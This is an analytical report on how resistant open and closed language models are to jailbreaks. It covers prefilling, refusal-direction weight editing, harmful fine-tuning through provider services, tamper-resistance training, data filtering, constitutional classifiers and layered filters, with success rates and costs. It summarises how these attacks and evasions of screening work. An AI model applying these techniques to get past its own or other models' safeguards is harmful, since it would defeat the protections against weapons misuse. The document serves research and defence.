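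The figure of over $14,000 for the other two models is a lower limit, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak whose cost it could calculate. That doesn't prove that none exists. If three in every 1,000 random combinations worked, independently of one another, a search of 1,000 would still find none about one time in twenty. The result does rule out success rates as high as those on Grok and Gemini.

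FAR.AI also left out some of the more complex and expensive attacks, including adaptive ones. Its test is therefore weak evidence of how long Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would withstand a skilled attacker with time to study their replies. The test didn't measure how useful the forbidden answers were either, so it doesn't show whether a $58 jailbreak of Grok would have helped anybody build a weapon.

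FAR.AI tested only closed models, so it did not compare them with open ones. Among the models it tested, the estimated cost varied by a factor of more than 100.

### Cisco's tests of closed and open models

Cisco has tested closed and open models in two separate studies. Both studies measured single-turn attacks, which consist of one message, and multi-turn attacks, which unfold over a conversation. Many common safety tests use only single messages. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) criticises this because real attackers can try again after a refusal.

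The closed-model study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks across all 15. The multi-turn success rate ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. In the open-model study, the multi-turn rates for the eight models ranged from 25.86% to 92.78%. The table shows all eight open models and some of the closed ones.

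| Model | Access | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | Closed | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Five Claude models | Closed | 2.19–3.64 | 11.16–16.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Open | 15.33 | 25.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 6.35 | 39.66 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Open | 7.42 | 48.36 |
| Phi-4 | Open | 6.35 | 54.20 |
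| DeepSeek v3.1 | Open | 18.07 | 79.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 12.70 | 86.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 16.70 | 87.02 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 21.97 | 92.78 |

Closed models have the lowest rates, but the two groups overlap a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro did worse in conversation than four of the eight open models. In several pairings of a closed and an open model in this table, the closed one was no harder to jailbreak with prompts.

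A good single-turn score does not reliably predict how well a model resists attacks in a conversation. Under 3% of single prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4, but about a quarter of multi-turn attacks did. For the open models, the average success rate rose from 13% to 64%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as two- to tenfold, although their figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. Nova 2 Lite did far better in conversation, so longer attacks are not always stronger. The single prompts and the conversations also drew on different material, so conversation alone does not explain the gap between the two columns.

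The table gives only a rough comparison of open and closed models, because the two studies tested models of different sizes and generations. Chang and colleagues credit Gemma 3 1B's low multi-turn rate to Google's attention to safety, but the model is tiny by current standards, so it may also have had trouble following a long conversation. They report 499 conversations across all eight open models, an average of about 62 per model, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

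In the open study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, both conducted the conversations and judged whether they had succeeded. A better attacker might have succeeded more often. The judge will also have made mistakes, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their results may include both false alarms and missed successes.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells AI Defense, a product that companies can put around a model to protect it, and both studies recommend this type of defence. That is a reason to trust the large differences between models more than the general message that no model is safe without additional protection. It does not make the measurements wrong, and the recommendation may be sound.

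### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The experts can learn and change plans as they go, which isn't possible in tests that measure a success rate on a fixed list of prompts. The standard is also demanding, because the jailbreak must extract information about as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give.

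The UK AI Security Institute reports that experts took 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of another released six months later. They broke the first with an attack that was already public, which succeeded on 98% of requests. The second required a complex new attack, which succeeded on 89%. This fortyfold increase in time is substantial progress for the defenders, but it comes from a single pair of models, which the institute does not name.

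The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. A novice would need much longer than a specialist's seven hours, and a provider might notice the attempts before they succeeded. But one working day is not much of an obstacle for a well-funded group with its own experts.

A model that is well protected against biological misuse may not be well protected against other misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) described one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biology and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have concentrated their strongest defences on a few categories. Jailbreaks posted online and company reports of strong safeguards can therefore both be accurate, if they concern different requests.

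Davies also compared recent models from different companies. One took about 30 minutes to break and another about 5 hours. He called time a rough measure, and it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. For example, a published attack can reduce the next person's work from hours to minutes.

The written summary of the talk describes open models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies does not give this figure in the transcript, where he says only that there has been much less progress when attackers can change the weights. According to the institute's report, experts broke open models much faster than well-defended closed ones, but took about as long as they did with closed models or categories that had weaker defences.

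A closed model's advantage over an open one could be large or almost nothing, depending on the closed model, and a single ratio would hide this. Fifteen times quicker than 5 hours is 20 minutes, which is not far from the 30 minutes that the weaker of Davies's two companies held out.

### Why scores are hard to compare

Someone testing a closed model is normally testing a whole service, and usually can't tell which layer stopped an attack. Someone running an open model on their own computer is testing only the model's trained refusals.

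For its Safety Index, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without external classifiers (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). This imitates what a determined person could do with each, so it is a reasonable way to estimate the risk of misuse. It is less suitable for comparing refusal training, because the closed models have extra protection that the open ones lack.

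The index, launched in December 2026, combines five tests. It gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so that a model that refused everything would not come first, but refusals count for more. One of the tests is based on Scale AI's *Fortress*, in which experts wrote more than a thousand adversarial prompts and paired each with a harmless counterpart. Another, which Artificial Analysis developed itself, checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used. Because the overall score combines both kinds of result, two models with the same score may not be equally hard to jailbreak.

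The same model can get very different results in different modes. When Cisco turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. This drop is larger than the gap between many open and closed models in Cisco's tests. A comparison that lists only "Grok 4.1 Fast" would omit a setting that matters as much as whether the model is open or closed.

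The ranking also depends on the kind of harm tested. FAR.AI and the institute concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, where companies have invested most. In Cisco's single-turn tests, closed models' weak points included hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A company could reasonably put less effort into preventing profanity than into preventing help with a pathogen. This would worsen its overall rate in Cisco's tests, so that rate doesn't measure the chance that somebody gets help with a weapon.

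Some tests use pictures as well as text. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes one on which GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 97.24% of cases, while the open Qwen3-VL and the closed Gemini 3 Pro both dropped to around 60%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on the security company Gray Swan's tests of a different problem, indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. Open models were generally more vulnerable. Within 15 attacks, Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. But a company whose models resist hidden instructions may still be poor at making them refuse a user who wants forbidden help.

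The attacker's effort can matter as much as the model. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, FAR.AI's experts found universal jailbreaks at about 26 times the rate of random search. Attack success rates can't be compared directly if one tester uses a fixed list of old prompts and another gives specialists a week.

Finally, the open and closed models in these studies mostly come from different companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* bases its conclusion about open models on an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If Z.ai spends less on safety than OpenAI or Anthropic, its model would probably refuse less reliably even if the weights were secret. A cleaner experiment would attack one open model twice with equal effort, once through a well-protected service and once as a local copy. The difference would show how much protection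 the service adds, apart from the effect of the model's training.

### Closure or investment?

As in the prompt-injection competition, secrecy can't explain the differences between closed models. FAR.AI attributes the strength of the two best models in its test to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. The institute, which has worked with several of the companies on their safeguards, similarly found in its own testing that a model's resistance to attack depended mainly on how much effort the company put into building and testing defences, and on which models it chose to protect with them.

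Neither organisation ran a controlled experiment, so they can't say exactly how much of the difference comes from money and effort. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the model that withstood attacks for 5 hours on biology but 10 minutes on other harms, with the same weights, company and type of access. Davies attributes the gap to the company's targeted work on biology. The subject may also explain part of it, since the institute notes that a category with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate customers.

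Investment seems to help open models too. Attack success rates ranged from 25.86% to 92.78% across the open models in the Cisco study by Chang and colleagues. The researchers link the lower rates to companies that emphasised safety in their technical documents, and the highest to companies that left safety to whoever deployed the model. A company's stated priorities are weak evidence of what it spent, but the range suggests that the developer of an open model can make it considerably harder to jailbreak by prompts.

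Keeping a model closed matters because it affects which safeguards stay in place. Trained refusals are part of the copy that people download, but a classifier or a monitoring team protects only a service that has one. Much of the progress that the institute observed came after companies added safeguards to their services. So a closed model with little besides trained refusals may be no harder to jailbreak with prompts than a carefully trained open one.

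Tests that use only prompts also make open models look safer than they are against a determined attacker. If gpt-oss-20b resists attacks in 60% of conversations, a company can use that result to estimate how its chatbot will handle users who can only send prompts. But somebody who has downloaded the model doesn't need a persuasive prompt, because they can remove its trained refusals.

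## Changing the model through its weights or a fine-tuning service

Someone with a copy of a model can write the start of its answers, edit its weights or train it further. Editing the weights requires a copy, but some companies let customers do the other two on the company's servers, so closed models can be vulnerable to them too.

### Writing the start of the answer

The program that runs a chat model joins the whole conversation into one text, marks where the answer should begin, and has the model continue from there. Anyone who controls this program can write the first words of the answer and let the model continue from them. Researchers call this prefilling. It takes very little code and doesn't change the weights.

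A GCG search looks for a suffix that makes a model likely to start by agreeing. Prefilling makes the search unnecessary, because the attacker writes the agreement. The attack then depends on how the model continues, which means on the probability

P(next token | request, opening written by the attacker)

As in the attacks by Wei and colleagues, a model rarely refuses after an agreeable opening. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that safety training mostly teaches a model to begin with a refusal, but in a prefill attack the attacker has already written the beginning. Suppose a model starts with a refusal 99% of the time, but refuses only 20% of the time after an agreeable opening. Prefilling that opening would raise its compliance from 1% to 80%.

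The three FAR.AI researchers tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open models from six developers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and prepared five versions of each kind of opening for every request. An attack counted as a success only if both judge models rated the reply as strong, usable help.

The single best kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for most of the other large recent models. An attacker who could try all 23 kinds succeeded on nearly 100% of requests for almost every model, and on 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

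The figures near 100% are for 115 attempts per request, so the researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefilling. Prefilling made only a modest difference to DeepSeek-R1, which gave harmful help at least once for 83% of the requests without it. Prefilling caused most of the failures of Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models, which refused much more consistently when asked directly.

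A generic phrase of agreement as the opening succeeded on 19.6% of requests, averaged over six recent models, while the best kind of opening averaged 73.7%. The choice of opening may explain why other studies disagree. Kien Do, a software developer at TrendAI Research, cites a paper by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis in which prefilling succeeded up to 77% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried one generic opening on the same model, without added protection, and succeeded at most 20% of the time.

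Models that reason before answering were vulnerable in a different way. Several wrote out the harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because someone running the model can read the reasoning, and the instructions were usually well organised.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was an exception. Prefilling its reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, but making it skip the reasoning and prefilling its final answer succeeded on at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An opening tailored to gpt-oss avoided most of this loss and still succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

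Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Most of their requests were also fairly general and needed little reasoning. The results show that prefilling reliably overcomes refusals, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker would get accurate help with a difficult technical problem.

FAR.AI found the same weakness in a much newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 5 November 2026. Four days later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with a maximum of 99.4% when they began its answer with a short piece of text. The text was the same for every request and worked for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so it was a universal jailbreak. A test that used only direct requests would have made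 Kimi K3.1 Pro look like one of the safest models available.

### Prefilling as a feature of a service

Some hosted services let customers prefill a model's answers, so an attacker can do this without downloading the model. Services allow it because honest customers find it useful. For example, a programmer can start a table and have the model fill in the rest. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses this feature.

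In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, entirely through DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every direct harmful request, but Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that prefilling succeeded 99.6% of the time. They estimate that an attacker would need about 150 minutes to develop the attack.

Removing prefilling would not have protected DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because two other attacks worked without the user writing any part of the answer. A jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded every time and took about 15 minutes to use. The other attack, in which the user claimed special authorisation, succeeded as often as prefilling. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

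Removing prefilling could matter more for a model with stronger defences against prompts. Anthropic used to let customers prefill Claude's answers but has not allowed it since Claude 4.6, and its service now returns an error if they try. An OpenAI engineer quoted by Do told a customer that the company had no plans to allow prefilling, but wished it could. Honest customers therefore lose something when a company withholds the feature.

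### Editing the weights

Someone who has a model's weights can also target the refusal direction that Ball and colleagues studied in adversarial suffixes. Editing the weights makes a lasting change that leaves the model hardly able to represent that direction, whereas a suffix pushes the network's internal values away from it for one prompt. People call this method of weight editing abliteration, and Hadley discusses it as a route to terrorist misuse.

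Someone editing the model estimates the refusal direction and alters the weights to remove it. This requires no further training, so it takes much less compute than fine-tuning. Only one person has to do it for each model, since others can download the edited copy.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine compared editing models with prefilling their responses. Given five attempts at each request, they got harmful help from edited versions of Qwen3-Next Thinking on 78.2% of requests, Qwen3-Next Instruct on 91.6% and gpt-oss-120b on 98.3%. Prefilling achieved similar rates on the original models with all 23 kinds of opening.

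Which method gave better answers depended on the model. A judge model preferred the prefilled answers from gpt-oss to those of its edited version in 86.9% of comparisons, but for the two Qwen models it preferred the edited versions' answers in 85.8% and 92.2%. The comparison was preliminary and covered clarity, completeness and depth, but not accuracy. Editing can damage a model's general abilities, so an attacker with the weights may do better to leave them unchanged and write the start of the answer instead.

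The largest models are harder to edit and run because of their size. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release. An ordinary home computer can't run a model that large. An attacker who doesn't want to rent suitable machines could look for a hosting company that allows prefilling.

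### Fine-tuning open and closed models

Fine-tuning can remove refusals by training the model on examples in which it complies. Kuo and colleagues cite an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), as evidence that a few harmful examples can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. As the study's title indicates, a customer can also weaken them by accident.

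A few examples are enough because the attacker usually isn't teaching the model anything new. A large model has already learned a good deal of dangerous knowledge from its original training data, and safety training mainly teaches it not to share that knowledge.

This also affects closed models when the developer sells fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a separate version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version through the developer's service. The customer can therefore change the model's weights without ever seeing them.

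In *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned an open model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. They combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, training each model to comply with that jailbreak.

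Each model received a harmfulness score based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest score was 6%, for Gemini. Afterwards, all four scored over 80% and rarely refused. Having public weights did not make the open model more vulnerable than the three closed ones, because the companies behind those had in effect sold the same kind of access.

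A high harmfulness score did not always mean a more dangerous model. One version of the open model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse. The researchers used a different version for their main result and read its answers to check that they were detailed. They also tried about a dozen jailbreak prompts on the original models. Most raised the harmfulness score somewhat, but few raised it nearly as much as fine-tuning did.

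### What a provider can check

A company that sells fine-tuning can scan the customer's examples before training. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, this offered little protection. Google's service did not block harmful examples before training. OpenAI's screened them, but the researchers got some through by hiding them among harmless ones. The same mixture appeared to fail against Anthropic's checks, but the researchers succeeded with a different set of harmless examples.

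Better scanning would catch more of these attempts, but if a handful of harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals, a scanner has to find nearly all of them. Even a perfect scanner would not stop customers from weakening refusals by accident.

The company can also test the new model on harmful requests before the customer can use it. All three companies let the researchers use models that had almost stopped refusing, so whatever tests they ran did not prevent the attack. Such a test is hard to design for a model that has learned to comply with harmful requests that use one particular jailbreak, because the model may still refuse every test request that doesn't use it.

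Finally, the company knows which account ordered the training and can monitor how the customer uses the altered model. If it finds misuse, it can close the account, which also cuts off the customer's access to the model because the weights never left the company's servers. Someone who fine-tunes an open model on their own computer can keep using it indefinitely.

Murphy and colleagues thought the companies were making little effort to prevent these attacks. They believed a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped every attack they used on the closed models, though they did not expect it to stop more sophisticated ones. They recommended that developers judge any model that customers can fine-tune, open or closed, as if it would never refuse a request. The tests date from early 2025, so they don't show how well the companies' current fine-tuning services would resist such attacks.

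### Training models to resist changes

If developers could make refusals survive editing and retraining, publishing the weights would be less risky. Researchers have tried to do this with additional training before release. Kuo and colleagues examined two leading methods, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) and SEAM.

TAR rehearses the attack. During training, the program repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples, and measures how strongly the attacked version prefers harmful answers to refusals. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would leave more of the refusals in place. If θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack, TAR tries to minimise

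harmfulness of the model with weights attack(θ)

whereas ordinary safety training looks only at the model with weights θ. A second part of the training keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to what they were.

SEAM aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each of which lowers the loss on the training examples. Let *h* be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples with respect to the weights, *b* the same gradient for harmless examples, and *η* the size of a step. A step that makes the model better at harmful answers changes its loss on harmless ones by approximately

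−*η* (*h* · *b*)

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, *h* · *b* is negative and the loss on harmless examples goes up. For instance, with a step size of 0.01 and a product of −20, the loss rises by 0.2. SEAM trains the model so that the gradients oppose each other. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples then makes it worse at everything else, so an attacker should end up with a model that is hardly worth using.

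Both methods are designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Kuo and colleagues applied TAR and SEAM to several small open models, then attacked them with weight editing and prefilling, neither of which involves training. They used another model to judge the replies. The table gives their attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B for three sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Protection | No attack (%) | Prefilling (%) | Weight editing (%) |
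|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results, including those for other models, as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Almost all of the rise comes from weight editing. Prefilling added at most nine percentage points in the table, but Kuo and colleagues used only one generic opening, the sort that did worst in FAR.AI's study, so a better opening might have added much more.

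SEAM hardly hindered weight editing because its trap works only against fine-tuning, which editing doesn't involve. TAR held up much better, with 26% on BeaverTails compared with 85% for the model without added protection.

The figures for TAR are less certain than the others. On HarmBench, the protected model complied with 29% of requests before any attack, which doesn't fit the summary's "below 10%". Kuo and colleagues also report two results for editing the TAR model on HarmBench, 33% in one table and 77% in another. If the higher figure is right, TAR protected the model much less on those requests.

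The success rates for weight editing also depend on the attacker being persistent. The researchers made up to 96 edited versions of the model and counted a request as a success if any version complied. Against SEAM, a single version chosen at random succeeded on only 4% of BeaverTails requests, while the version that had done best on a separate set of requests succeeded on 58%. A determined attacker could test the versions in the same way, so the higher figures are more realistic.

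Kuo and colleagues propose a further defence that trains models against weight editing as well as other attacks. Added to the existing methods, it lowered the success of editing, prefilling and the two combined by 10–20%. The gain is modest, and they tested the defence on models far smaller than the leading ones. The protected models also generally became worse at following ordinary instructions, so a developer would be making the model worse for every user in order to slow down the few who attack it.

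### Removing dangerous material from the training data

TAR and SEAM leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep people from getting it out. Developers can also prevent the model from learning it. The best-known test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks*, the researchers focused on biological threats. They used a list of suspicious keywords and a trained classifier to find high-risk material, and removed about 8–9% of the training data. They then trained models from scratch on the rest and compared them with models trained on all the data and with models that had received advanced safety training.

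The filtered models did as well as the others on standard tests such as common-sense reasoning and science questions. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on up to 25,000 papers on subjects such as virology and bioweapons. The models still resisted this after 10,000 training steps and more than 300 million tokens, which the researchers describe as more than ten times better than earlier methods.

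Filtering also helps against attacks that involve no training. Prefilling can make a model start explaining something, and weight editing can stop it from refusing, but neither can supply facts the model never learned. The model may instead give a confident wrong answer.

An attacker with the missing papers could still put the relevant passages in the prompt, and the model might be able to use them. An attacker with more computing power could train the model for longer than the researchers did. The developer has to filter the data before training, so the method can't protect models that are already trained. A filter that removes material on dangerous viruses will also remove some useful biology.

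Moonshot AI tried a commercial version of this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the company removed hacking material from the model's training data and practice tasks, while keeping general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the result.

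That is a much smaller effect than the Oxford team reported, and K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on the test. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to IT之家, so the filtering brought Kimi below one of its competitors. One likely reason for the small effect is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another may be that filtering the later data would not erase what the earlier Kimi K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with more training.

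FAR.AI's prefilling test included requests for help with cyberattacks, and the filtered Kimi model complied with those too. Filtering had made it somewhat less skilled at hacking, but had not made it harder to get the model to try.

### Secrecy and the choice of features

Secrecy helps most directly against weight editing, because outsiders can't edit weights they don't have. It also prevents them from fine-tuning a model without the company's knowledge and from keeping the fine-tuned weights.

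A closed model's exposure to prefilling and fine-tuning attacks depends largely on which features its developer offers. Claude's weights were secret before and after Anthropic withdrew prefilling, so any gain in security came from withdrawing the feature. In the 2025 tests, secrecy did not protect GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku or Gemini 1.5 Pro, because their developers sold fine-tuning services that let customers change the weights without seeing them. If a closed model's service offers neither feature, attackers have to rely on prompts.

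But withholding a feature only works if users can't run the model somewhere else. If DeepSeek removed prefilling from its service, anyone who wanted it could use another copy of the same model. Anthropic's decision to withhold prefilling applies to everyone who uses the newer Claude models, because there are no public copies.

Withholding fine-tuning would be a considerable loss to customers who need a model adapted to their own work. A company that wants to keep selling it can check the fine-tuned model's answers with an external classifier, as Murphy and colleagues suggested, because the customer's training doesn't change the classifier.

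## External classifiers and what they add to closed models

An external classifier only has to detect harmful text, while a chat model's refusal training has to be balanced against everything else the model learns. Anthropic has described in some detail how it builds the classifiers that guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a working filter

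Sharma and colleagues (2025) built the first version of Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. They argue that a person without scientific training would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions to make a chemical or biological weapon, and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong.

Building the classifier starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without the allowed list, the classifier would block many more harmless questions.

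A language model without safety training then writes requests that cover every category on both lists, along with answers to them. Software expands and varies the set by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks also invents new ones. The developers add harmless material from contractors. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate fresh examples without collecting them by hand.

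Finally, the developers fine-tune two language models on the examples, one as an input classifier and the other as an output classifier. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. It also learns to block prompts that arrange a code for the answer, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier. After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The classifier has to make this estimate early because the service can't take back words the user has already seen.

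### The results of 2025

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safety training would give. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none got all ten answers with one jailbreak.

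One report seemed to have succeeded until the researchers found a fault in the service, which could let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the other high-scoring reports relied on weaknesses in the grading. For example, some testers obtained very long answers that happened to include enough of the points on the grader's list.

The prototype was also far too strict for a product, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a cheaper and more lenient version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it on jailbreak prompts that included techniques absent from its training. Adding the classifiers to Claude's trained refusals cut the share of these attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

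The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that this increase is not statistically significant.

The 4.4% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks. In February 2025 Anthropic held a week-long public challenge in which people could adapt their attacks. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The most successful techniques included codes, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

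Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could study them. But the challenge was short and the largest advertised prize was $20,000, so it is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do in months.

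### What the successor changed

The first classifiers read prompts and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a classifier that reads both together, but it needed about 50% more computing power. They reduced this by first screening all traffic with a lighter classifier, which passed on about a tenth of it. The lighter classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only sends the exchange on for a closer check.

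In the final system, a linear probe does the screening. As Claude writes, its network computes a large number of internal values. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of internal values, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes *a*, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

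The probe passed about 5.5% of Claude's traffic to an external classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide what to block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added about 1% to the computation required.

The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

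| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Test queries | Running cost (first version = 100) | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain because the testers found so few jailbreaks. If the final system were no better than the two-stage system without a probe, testers making 198,000 queries would still find one jailbreak or none about 48% of the time. If it were no better than the oldest system, they would do so about 12% of the time. These estimates assume that testers find jailbreaks independently and at a steady rate. The testers also faced different questions and rewards in different rounds.

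Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. However, the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, measured in a small sample for an earlier version. According to the table, refusals of real traffic fell by about a third between the first system and the last.

The testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of work. They hadn't found one for the two-stage system without a probe either, but experts working outside the reward programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

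### Whether layers multiply

Suppose a service has three filters, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. But if all three miss the same attacks, 10% succeed, and the second and third filters add no protection.

For two filters that read the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

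share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, both miss the same 1% when their misses are uncorrelated and the same 10% when they are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.4, both miss 4.6%, more than four times the figure for independent filters.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often filters fail together on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Three Claude models acting as judges missed 10.5%, 10.5% and 17% of the actions. All three missed the same 4.6%, compared with about 0.2% if their errors had been independent. This is roughly halfway between independence and the worst possible result of 10.5%.

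Pairing a judge with a different kind of filter worked better. Yang paired one judge with a program that searches for fixed patterns of text. The program missed 13.4% of the harmful actions on its own, but together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. However, the program missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection it wasn't designed for. A filter that misses half of attacks will let through about half of those the other filter misses, even if their errors are independent.

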